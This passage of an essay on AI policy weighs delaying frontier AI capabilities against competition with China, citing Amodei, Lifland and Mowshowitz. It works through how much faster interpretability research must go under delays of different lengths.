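The first argument against holding a capability back is competition from China. By Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a longer delay by the United States alone would give up the lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. No such agreement with China exists, and it would have to cover methods that can be stored in a file as well as data centres that are visible from the air. Companies also give up little by supporting a delay until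 a rival could gain from it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's strategy of leading the race to improve everyone's standards encourages the others to race too.

Both cases are fairly strong, but they are about delays of different lengths. A delay of several months, required by American law and no longer than the American lead, looks attainable if Congress or the White House wants it, but a delay of several years looks out of reach without China. In the earlier example, where an inspection method is six years away and dangerous agents are two years away, interpretability research would have to go 2.4 times as fast as now with a six-month delay, and almost three times as fast with a delay of two or three days.
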